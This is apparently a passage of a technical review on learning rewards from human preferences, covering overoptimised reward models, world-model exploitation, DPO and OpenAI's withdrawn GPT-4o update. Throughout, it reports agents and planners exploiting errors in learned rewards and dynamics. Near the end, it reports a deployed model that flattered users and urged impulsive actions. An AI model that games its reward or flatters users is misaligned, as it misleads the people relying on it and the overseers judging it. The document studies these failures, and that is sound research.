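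The planner compares 256 variations that are nearly alike, so it needs a reward model that can rank close pairs. People can easily tell that an open drawer is better than a flailing arm, but the planner rarely has to choose between outcomes that different. Answering "can't tell" is therefore more harmful than it looks, although the evidence is ten runs per condition on one task. Human labels are not worse than synthetic labels in general, since they did better on the plate task for the same 300 pairs (1,066 against 499).

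Search did help on one task, which was to open a window. Hard search raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. Random changes to the cloned policy's plan lowered the return much less there than on the other tasks, and using the reward model to choose among the variations more than made up for the loss.

More labels also helped on some tasks. With 2,000 synthetic comparisons instead of 500, hard search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948, but it still lowered the return on the plate task from 977 to 319.

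### Why held-out accuracy gave little warning

Held-out comparisons come from the same recordings as the training data. The drawer recordings included attempts with anything from no random error to a great deal, and most pairs from such a mixture are easy to judge. Bakshi and Bose also measured the correlation between predicted and true returns across the planner's own 256 variations. The reward model trained on 500 drawer labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its correlation across the variations was only 0.07, hardly better than chance. Hopper's reward model looked much worse on the recorded data, where its single-step predictions had a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward, but its correlation across the planner's variations was 0.66.

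A reward model that takes camera images as input failed in the same way. It had a held-out accuracy of 0.87 on the drawer comparisons, about the same as the model that received the state, but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

Optimisation also takes the agent to states that the recordings don't cover, as with the spinning arm in Reacher. Tien and colleagues measured this for the feeding task. On the recorded states, a reward model fitted to noisy answers was closer to the true reward than one fitted to perfect answers, but it was further from the true reward on the states that the trained agents visited. Likewise, a larger network matched the true reward better than a smaller one on the recorded states and worse on the states that the agent visited.

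Held-out error is sometimes useful. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation about equally well, whether they reached that loss through a larger network or more data. Their held-out pairs were answers from the policy they were about to optimise, which may be why the measure was more informative. It can rank similar reward models under similar conditions, but a value such as 0.97 doesn't show how much optimisation a reward model can withstand.

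Designers can't rely on a suspicious rise in predicted reward as a warning either. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the predicted return for the whole attempt rose sharply as the true return fell, as Tien and colleagues also found. But on the plate task, and with human labels, the predicted return fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the planner kept choosing plans that looked good at the time and then abandoning them for others at the next step.

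### Comparing the remedies

A common remedy is to train several reward models and distrust behaviour on which they disagree. A "cautious ensemble" does this by scoring each plan as the average of five reward models minus one standard deviation. Another remedy, $\chi^2$ weighting, changes how the planner turns scores into weights. Plans that score below a cut-off get no weight, and above it the weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially, so one extreme score has less influence. The table compares the remedies that Bakshi and Bose tried.

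| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search, cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| ordinary hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| $\chi^2$ weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| $\chi^2$ weights, average of five models | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
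| calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The cautious ensemble helped a great deal on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the planner had found unfamiliar states that the five models scored differently. It helped little on the other tasks. Models trained on the same labels share many mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. $\chi^2$ weighting helped mainly by keeping the planner closer to its starting plan. At the same distance from that plan, it gave about the same true return as exponential weights. The KL penalty behaved similarly in the language model experiments.

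Calibrated search adds a measurement of how far to trust the reward model. Its justification is a bound on what the planner can lose. Let $w_i$ be the weight of plan $i$ divided by its equal share, so that every $w_i$ is 1 when the planner doesn't search. Let $s$ be the root mean square of $w_i-1$, and let $\sigma$ now be the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the plans. Then

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \text{predicted gain}-\sigma s$$

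Suppose the predicted returns of 256 plans are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. Putting all the weight on the top plan gives a predicted gain of about 2.8, but $s$ is about 16, so the planner is guaranteed only to lose no more than 5.2. Spreading the weight equally over the best 64 plans gives a smaller predicted gain of 1.27, but $s$ is 1.73 and the guaranteed gain is 0.40. If the errors vary as much as the predicted returns, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and the planner should not search. Bakshi and Bose prove that $\chi^2$ weights at a suitable temperature give the best possible guarantee.

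To estimate $\sigma$, a person picks the better variation in each of 100 pairs of the planner's own variations. If the reward model ranks a share $c$ of the pairs the same way, the estimated correlation between predicted and true returns is $\sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$. For example, a 65 percent match gives a correlation of 0.45, which is enough for a mild search. If only half the pairs match, the correlation is zero and the planner weights all its variations equally.

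This was the safest method in the table. It succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks, while ordinary hard search often failed. But its returns there were 5 to 14 percent below those of the cloned policy, which uses no reward model. With human drawer labels, it scored 852 because it did not search. On these tasks, it limited the damage from a poor reward model but did not make the model useful. Hopper was the exception, where it slightly outperformed the cloned policy. On the window task, where search helps, it lost some of the benefit by being cautious.

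A program that knew the true returns ranked the pairs for these results. When the researcher who had labelled the drawer clips ranked the 100 pairs instead, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10. Calibration can't detect a mistake that the reward model learned from the person doing the calibrating. Both researchers marked about 70 percent of the pairs as ties. The remaining pairs were easy to rank, which made the reward model look better than it was. Correcting for the ties raised the first researcher's result to 10 of 10.

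Collecting labels on the planner's own behaviour improved the return more. The researchers fitted a reward model to 250 drawer comparisons, let the planner search against it, and used the resulting behaviour for 250 more. Hard search then had a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 comparisons came from the original recordings. Adding a cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. This was about as good as the result with 2,000 ordinary comparisons, and better than the cloned policy. However, a synthetic labeller judged all the comparisons, and a person might well have marked many of the new pairs as ties.

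Gao and colleagues had calculated the benefit of this approach from their own curve. If a designer retrains the reward model $k$ times at equally spaced distances up to $d$, the final gold score rises by $\beta d\log k$, provided that each new reward model is as good in its own region as the first was. For reinforcement learning with the values used earlier, four rounds at $d=2$ would add about 0.7. Fresh labels reduce the error caused by unfamiliar behaviour, but not the random error in the reward model.

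Penalties for departing from the recorded behaviour have had mixed results. Tien and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate how far the agent had departed from that behaviour, then subtracted a penalty based on the estimate from the reward. Performance got even worse, because the agent could exploit errors in this network as well as in the reward model.

The planner results come from simulation, with small reward models, two human labellers and ten runs in most conditions. Bakshi and Bose disclose that they used Claude, an AI system, for the experiment code and the derivations, and say they reviewed all of it. The preprint's findings need independent replication, especially its claim about close pairs. Its advice to test a reward model on the behaviour the optimiser will choose from has wider support, since the failures in Reacher, the feeding task and the two-room grid all involved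 behaviour that the comparisons had hardly covered.

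## Experiments that combine learned representations with learned rewards

Most of the experiments described so far tested learned representations and learned rewards separately. The zero-shot agents of Bagatella and colleagues received exact rewards from a simulator, and most of the reward models that failed under optimisation received the simulator's description of the state. An agent that learns about its environment without rewards and then learns the reward from people could need far fewer comparisons, because experience without rewards is easier to collect than people's judgements. It could also suffer from errors in both the representation and the reward model.

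### Exploring before the first comparison

An untrained robot moves at random, so a person who compares its first clips mostly chooses between two kinds of twitching. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, had the agent explore before anyone answered a question. During this phase, the agent generates its own reward:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s$ among those the agent has visited. The reward is high in states unlike those already visited, so the agent learns to produce varied movements. The comparisons begin after 10,000 steps.

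PEBBLE also reuses old experience by training with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores every step and learns from it many times. The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues instead used algorithms that learn from recent behaviour and then discard it. Each stored step carries the reward that the reward model gave it at the time. These rewards go out of date when new comparisons change the model, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each change.

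The agent in PEBBLE receives the simulator's state, so there is no learned encoder. PEBBLE tests only whether learning without rewards can reduce the number of comparisons needed. On three tasks in which simulated bodies walk or run, agents trained from 1,400 synthetic comparisons did as well as agents trained with soft actor-critic on the true reward. The 2017 method, rebuilt with a newer algorithm and given at least as many comparisons, did worse than that algorithm trained on the true reward.

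PEBBLE also matched the true reward on six Meta-World tasks, but with many more comparisons. Four of the tasks had budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons, while sweeping an object into a hole and opening a drawer had budgets of 25,000 or 50,000. A program answered all of these comparisons. At the three to five seconds per answer that contractors took in 2017, a person would need 21 to 35 hours to answer even 25,000.

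Lee and colleagues added the changes one at a time to measure what each contributed on a task in which a four-legged robot walks. Recalculating old rewards helped a great deal, and exploration helped further. Exploration also improved the 2017 method on two of the three locomotion tasks. That method cannot learn from stored exploratory steps, so the improvement must come from more informative clips or a better starting policy. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

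In a few further tests, the researchers answered the questions themselves, spending no more than an hour on each test. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. The 2017 backflip took about 900 comparisons, though nobody has compared the two methods on it under the same conditions. Another test showed that human feedback can also improve the behavior an agent learns. An agent trained on the benchmark's own walking reward earned the maximum score while using only one of its two legs. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

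### A reward model that also predicts what happens next

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) learn the representation inside the reward model. Their method, REED, encodes the state and the action separately, joins the two encodings into one vector, and computes the reward from that vector with a single linear layer. The network also uses this vector to predict the representation of the next state. Preference comparisons train the network to compute the reward, and every step the agent has taken trains it to predict the next state's representation.

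The prediction task has much more data to learn from than the reward model does. Fifty comparisons between clips of 50 steps cover at most 5,000 steps, while the prediction task also uses all the steps nobody judged. If pulling a drawer from the left and pulling it from the right lead to similar next states, the prediction task should give them similar vectors, so a comparison involving one also helps the reward model score the other.

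Metcalf and colleagues added REED to PEBBLE in two versions. The matching version trains the predicted representation of the next state to match the actual one, using a stop-gradient but no negative examples. The contrastive version trains the model to pick out the real next state from among others. The table shows the true reward the agent collected, averaged over training, as a fraction of what an agent trained on the true reward collected. MRN, a rival extension of PEBBLE, uses the policy's performance to update the reward model. Each figure is the mean of ten runs with error-free synthetic labels.

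| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | REED, matching | REED, contrastive | MRN | PEBBLE with more comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-legged walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.74 (500) |
| four-legged walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.56 (500) |
| cheetah run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.86 (500) |
| press a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.66 (10,000) |
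| sweep into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.28 (10,000) |

With 50 comparisons, the better version of REED did almost as well as PEBBLE with 500 on the first task, better on the second and somewhat worse on the third. Metcalf and colleagues claim a tenfold reduction in comparisons, which is roughly right for these tasks but not for the two with a robot arm. Their abstract also says that REED recovered 83 percent of the true reward's performance, compared with 38 percent for PEBBLE. In their table, however, the 83 percent is MRN's result, and REED's best on that task is 65 percent.

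The matching version failed completely on the robot arm because its representations collapsed. It uses the SimSiam loss, which also scored lowest of the 19 losses Li and colleagues tested.

Metcalf and colleagues replaced the prediction task with one based on altered images to check whether any extra task could help simply by making it harder for the network to memorise a few comparisons. They concluded that the gains come from learning about dynamics.

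Comparisons also train REED's encoder, so it can learn to represent a detail that the prediction task ignores if some of the clips show it. Fifty comparisons would rarely include a loose screw on the drawer's rail, so REED may save fewer comparisons for an owner who cares about such details.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

Exploration and comparison normally require the robot to do bad things before a person can object to them. ReQueST avoids this by learning a dynamics model from earlier recordings. It uses the dynamics model to search for hypothetical behaviour that would be informative to ask about, shows it to a person, updates the reward model and repeats. A person can then label a crash as unsafe without any car having crashed during training.

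Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, rebuilt ReQueST and proposed a successor, DROPJ. They tested both in a racing game seen from above, in which the car should cover as much track as possible without driving on the grass. DROPJ has four steps:

1. An encoder compresses each image of 84 by 84 pixels into 32 numbers, and a dynamics model learns to predict the next 32 from recorded driving. A decoder turns any such vector back into a picture.
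2. A person drives inside this learned simulator, deliberately visiting unsafe states as well as safe ones.
3. The person compares pairs of 20-step clips taken from these imaginary drives and gives a reason for each preference. A reward model is fitted to the answers.
4. The real car plans with both models. It imagines many sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest predicted return, carries out the first few actions and plans again.

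The second step replaces ReQueST's search, which took more than three minutes to generate a single 50-step clip. A person would have had to wait about four hours for the 75 clips used to train ReQueST's best model. Driving in the simulator took five minutes in total and produced more varied clips. When Kazantzidis and colleagues used the same kind of feedback for both sets of clips (labels of "good", "unsafe" or "neutral" for single steps), the clips from human driving led to higher returns, though the difference was only weakly significant ($p=0.06$). They found no difference in how often the car drove on the grass.

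The reasons change the label in the Bradley–Terry loss. The program first asks whether each clip is safe. If only one is, that clip gets a label of 1. If both are safe, the person says which is better, and the preferred clip gets a label of 0.75. The loss for a label of 0.75 is lowest when the returns differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training keeps pushing the two returns apart. A preference for safety therefore produces a larger difference in returns than a preference for speed.

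Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem that such reward models prioritise safety. Their proof shows that safety labels affect training more when the model's predictions are uncertain, but not that the resulting policy is safe, since that also depends on the dynamics model and the planner.

The experiments are more persuasive. During training, a standard algorithm that learned in the real game from the game's true reward spent about 50,000 steps on the grass, while the methods that trained inside the learned simulator spent none. When the trained cars drove in the real game, DROPJ left the road significantly less often than a version trained on 500 comparisons without reasons ($p=0.02$). DROPJ also had a lower return, because its car slowed down for turns. Giving reasons added only about half a second per answer.

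Each of these tests compares ten drives by the best model of each method, so it doesn't measure how much the result depends on who labels the clips. A second labeller provides some evidence on that. The car trained on this person's answers never touched the grass in its test drives and had an average return of 2,086, close to the first labeller's result and below the standard algorithm's return of about 2,800. The two labellers disagreed on 2 percent of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23 percent of the others, excluding pairs that either skipped.

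DROPJ tolerates disagreement about pairs of safe clips well. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers corrupted 60 percent of the answers about those pairs. Errors about unsafe clips did much more damage, and the method broke down once more than 15 percent of those answers were wrong.

The reasons had less clear benefits when there were several hazards. In a version with grass, potholes and other cars, giving all three hazards more weight than speed reduced collisions with cars but increased contact with potholes and grass. Lowering the weight for other cars also led to contact with potholes, because collisions pushed the agent's car into them.

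### What the recordings have to contain

The method lets people judge unsafe states without causing new accidents during training, but it needs earlier recordings of such states. The dynamics model can simulate driving on grass only because the recordings include it. Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 drives by playing the game themselves, mostly safely but sometimes leaving the road on purpose. For real robots, they suggest using past failures or harmless substitutes, such as a vehicle that gently touches a foam barrier or a robot that drops plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Where a failure would be catastrophic, such as driving off a cliff, they suggest treating closeness to the edge as the unsafe state.

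When the researchers trained the simulator on 25 drives instead of 600, it could hardly reproduce a turn, yet DROPJ's performance fell only a little, and less than that of the version without reasons. With 10 drives, planning no longer worked and the car could barely drive. The harder version of the game needed 800 drives, and performance there generally fell more with less data.

The car coped surprisingly well with driving the track in the opposite direction, and with a new colour for either the grass or the road. Its performance dropped sharply when both colours changed at once. The researchers think the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green. That would be reward misidentification, but the encoder had never seen the new colours either, so it is unclear from this test whether the reward model or the encoder failed.

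### Planning to gather better comparisons

A learned dynamics model can also help an agent decide what to do next in the real environment so that the resulting clips are worth comparing. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, start without any recordings and train several reward models, dynamics models and value models at once. (A value model estimates the return beyond the end of a plan.) The agent imagines many plans and scores each by

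$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\hat r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\hat q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)$$

Here $H$ is the length of the plan, $\hat r_t$ is the average predicted reward, and $\hat q_H$ is the average estimate of the reward after the plan ends. Each $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty of one group of models, mostly by how much its members disagree, and the program adjusts the weights $\lambda$ during training. The agent replans after every action. For comparison, the program picks pairs of executed segments with high predicted reward but uncertain reward models. Once the comparison budget runs out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

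UBP2 adds uncertainty to a plan's score, whereas the cautious ensemble that Bakshi and Bose tested subtracts it. Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has a predicted return of 4 with an uncertainty of 2. With a weight of 1, the cautious planner scores them 4.5 and 2 and picks the first. UBP2 scores them 5.5 and 6 and picks the second. The cautious choice makes sense for a robot that can no longer learn, because an overrated plan harms it. While a robot is still collecting comparisons, UBP2's choice makes sense because the robot finds out from trying an overrated plan that the prediction was wrong.

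In experiments where a program answered the preference comparisons, Nabail and colleagues report that UBP2 learned Meta-World tasks from less experience, on average, than methods without a dynamics model and planners that ignore uncertainty. They also prove that the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero as the agent gains experience, assuming that the environment and reward are smooth and the models' uncertainty estimates are correct.

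UBP2 lacks ReQueST's protection against accidents because the agent must actually carry out the behavior that people would compare, and it seeks out states it knows little about. Needing less experience reduces the chances of an accident, but the score doesn't steer the agent away from accidents.

### How a planner exploits a learned dynamics model

A planner searches for high predicted returns, so it can find errors in the dynamics model just as it finds errors in the reward model. Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it by analogy with Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards. A learned dynamics model and the true dynamics are exploitable if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

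The main theorem also resembles the earlier one. Such a pair exists among stochastic policies unless the two models rank all policies in the same order or one of them rates all policies equally. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove the problem. A designer can find an imperfect but safe proxy reward for nearly any finite set of policies, whereas the paper gives a case in which no imperfect but safe dynamics model exists.

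As with reward hacking, the theorem shows only that a reversal exists, and it may be tiny. A second result therefore asks when the two models can disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions, so that each rates a different policy higher by more than that amount. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the largest error in the learned model's predictions, measured as the greatest difference in the probability of any event after any action in any state. Disagreements larger than $\varepsilon$ are impossible if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

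$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this gives 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. For a discount factor of 0.99, the same guarantee would need an error of about 0.0001.

To see why the horizon matters so much, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it holds the drawer open, and each step has a 1 percent chance that the drawer comes off its rails and the reward stops for good. The recordings never include this event, so the dynamics model assigns it zero probability.

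| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Predicted return | True return | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 |

The prediction for each step is wrong by only 1 percent, but over the longer horizon the robot's predicted return is about twice its actual return. The robot would reject any safer policy with a return between 50.3 and 100. These are the largest overestimates that a 1 percent error per step can cause at these horizons.

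The guarantee is hard to use because $\delta$ is the error in the worst state, not an average. If the learned model is completely wrong about one state that nobody recorded, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$, which allows almost no planning. The proofs also cover only fully observed environments with finitely many states.

### Using human judgement to correct what the agent has learned

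In the work above, people judge only how good the behaviour is. People can also give information about which differences matter or what is physically possible.

In SIRL, which Metcalf and colleagues describe briefly, people judge which behaviours are similar, and a contrastive loss gives those behaviours similar representations. For example, an owner might say that two clips of the robot closing the drawer are alike even though the arm took different paths, but that a third clip is different because a screw was lying on the rail. This would encourage the encoder to retain information about the screw. However, the method requires extra answers, and the owner has to notice the screw and consider it when judging similarity.

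Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use comparisons to correct the dynamics model. A person would see two imagined segments and pick the one that is more realistic. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, but the logarithm of each segment's probability under the dynamics model takes the place of its return. For segments of a single step with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the predicted chance that the person picks the first is

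$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\log p-\log q)}}=\frac{p}{p+q}$$

Suppose the robot pulls the drawer's handle, and the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the drawer sliding open and 0.6 to the hand passing through the wood. The predicted chance that a person picks the sliding drawer over the other outcome is 0.25. If the person picks it, training raises its probability relative to the other outcome. A recorded pull would be more informative, because it would raise the true outcome's probability relative to every alternative at once.

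Learning from scratch therefore requires a very large number of comparisons. In four small puzzle games, a million comparisons produced about the same error as a thousand recorded steps in two games and a lower error in the other two. In the largest case, a five-by-five sliding-tile puzzle, the error was 0.01 with comparisons and 0.66 with recorded steps, so a thousand comparisons per recorded step is only a rough equivalence.

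Repairing a model that is already mostly right takes far fewer labels. RENEW trains several dynamics models and focuses its questions on states where their predictions differ. The table shows the share of maze transitions predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 labels.

| Maze | Before | Questions from random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 by 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
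| 15 by 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 by 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Each question offers four possible outcomes, and picking the most realistic one yields three labels, so 1,600 labels may require only about 530 questions. Targeting the questions also preserved what the model had already learned. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, 100,000 labels from random states made the model worse, while RENEW improved it.

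Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe this as repairing exploitation. They measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but didn't test whether an agent that plans with the repaired model stops exploiting it. All the labels came from a program that knew the true transitions. The argument that people could give these labels instead rests on research showing that even infants expect solid objects not to pass through each other. People could plausibly notice a hand going through a drawer, but they are less likely to notice a drawer that slides slightly too easily.

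### How the errors combine

Suppose a robot learns its encoder, dynamics model and reward model. The encoder omits a screw on a drawer's rail, so the dynamics model predicts that the drawer will close smoothly. The reward model assigns high reward to closed drawers, so the planner chooses to close the drawer, and no part of the agent detects the problem.

Researchers have measured the first kind of error mainly in encoders tested on their own, such as those that left out the falling fruit or the Atari ball. DROPJ offers a small example in a combined system. In its game, the car earns points for reaching new track tiles, but the decoded pictures did not show the tiles clearly, so the person labelling single steps had to guess from the accelerator and nearby turns whether the car had reached a new one.

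Decoded pictures can also hide the encoder's errors. When a person compares real video, a reward model loss that stays high can be a sign that the encoder has merged states the person judges differently. Pictures decoded from the merged vectors don't show the difference, so the reward model fits the person's answers well and the loss is low despite the missing information. This follows from how the method works, but the DROPJ experiments did not test it.

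Errors in dynamics models are well documented. Between 12 and 16 percent of the predicted transitions in the RENEW mazes were wrong before the repair. Both DROPJ labellers skipped 172 of the same 600 pairs, partly because the simulator had generated clips containing things that don't exist in the environment.

It is less clear that a reward model would give a high reward to an impossible success, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that it could. In their example, one imagined route through a maze takes seven steps and another takes three by going through a wall. A person asked which is better at the task may pick the shorter one, which would train the reward model to favour the dynamics model's mistake. They suggest asking which route is more realistic, but they did not ask people either question. DROPJ's labellers could skip such clips. Skipped clips are neither rewarded nor penalised,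 so the reward model's score for an impossible event depends on how it generalises.

Simple bounds suggest that dynamics errors matter more than reward errors when plans are long. A reward model that is wrong by at most 0.01 per step misjudges a return by at most 0.1 over an effective horizon of 10, and by at most 1 over a horizon of 100. For a dynamics model with an error of 0.01, the bounds are 0.8 and 49.7, as in the drawer example. If both models are imperfect, the bounds add up. Planning makes the errors more likely to coincide, because a plan that benefits from both scores higher than a plan that benefits from one.

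To measure this, researchers would have to replace each learned part in turn with an exact one and record the true return each time. Bakshi and Bose did some of this by comparing learned rewards with the true reward, and found that hard search also lowered the return with a learned dynamics model. They didn't vary the encoder this way, so the full chain from a dropped detail to an approved failure remains untested, although researchers have observed errors in each of its parts.

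## Evidence from systems in use

Language models combine both proposals in products that hundreds of millions of people use. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which requires no rewards or labels. They can then turn the network into a reward model, as Liu and colleagues describe, by adding a layer that converts its representation of a prompt and an answer (12,288 numbers in the largest version of GPT-3) into a score. Developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, not just the new layer, so the representation can change to include details that predicting text didn't require.

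Developers of these products learn of many faults only because users or staff notice something odd, and must then trace the cause.

### From clips to answers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 with a reward model learned from human preferences and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, and the researchers fitted the reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The environment only supplies customers' prompts. The model receives one at random, answers it and gets a reward, which ends the episode.

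This environment has no dynamics to learn. It leaves out everything the answer causes, such as a decision the user makes because of it. The contractors were not the users, so they had to guess what the users wanted.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

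Contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of those four groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6 percent of the time. The small difference is reassuring, although the company had selected all the contractors with the same screening test.

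The instructions are a greater concern. During training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from judgments made under different priorities than the researchers' own.

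### Training without a separate reward model

InstructGPT's designers fitted a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning against it, with the usual KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do both in one step. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. The policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty is

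$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, so designers can't use this formula directly. But they can solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Writing $h(x,y)$ for the remaining term, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

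$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l))}}\right]$$

This is the usual reward model loss with $h$ as the reward. Because $h$ depends only on the language model and its starting point, training adjusts the language model itself until its probabilities fit the comparisons.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely before training, and 73.1 percent of people prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry model then puts the difference in reward at 1. With a penalty weight of $\beta=1$, the trained model gives the first answer 73.1 percent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives that answer 99.995 percent of the time. A weak penalty can thus make the model nearly always give an answer that about 27 percent of people don't prefer.

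Rafailov and colleagues reported that direct preference optimisation matched or exceeded ordinary reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. The method is also much simpler to run, but it still assumes that people's errors follow the logistic formula, and later work found that heavy optimisation lowers quality with this method too. It also lacks an advantage that Leike and colleagues claimed for reward modelling, that people can inspect the agent's aim separately from its skill. Because the method normally uses a fixed set of comparisons, nobody judges the new kinds of answer that the model begins to give during training.

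### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please the user. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

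OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and chooses the weight of each. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and included fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

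This can happen even if the scores from each signal stay the same. In a hypothetical case, the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the frank answer's combined score is 0.4 points higher. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points. OpenAI has not published the weights it gives these signals or explained how it produces the primary signal.

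The company had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| automated tests, including tests of behaviour | generally good |
| trial with a small number of users | users seemed to like the model |
| conversations with expert testers | some thought it felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not explicitly flagged |
| safety tests | mostly concerned harm by malicious users |
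| test for sycophancy | none in the release process |

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. These ratings would probably have been good whether or not the answers were better. Only the testers' impressions suggested that something was wrong. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signs from users and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

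A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may be reporting accurately that they enjoyed it, whereas the people Wen and colleagues studied approved wrong answers because they couldn't find the errors. The rating covers one answer at one moment, and the harm may come later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. An environment that ends after each answer can't account for later effects unless the person judging the answer anticipates them.

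Most of the changes that OpenAI announced concerned how it checks models before release. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first. OpenAI was also revising how it uses feedback in training, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a rating given within seconds, but it takes longer to measure, and users may be satisfied with a model that doesn't benefit them.

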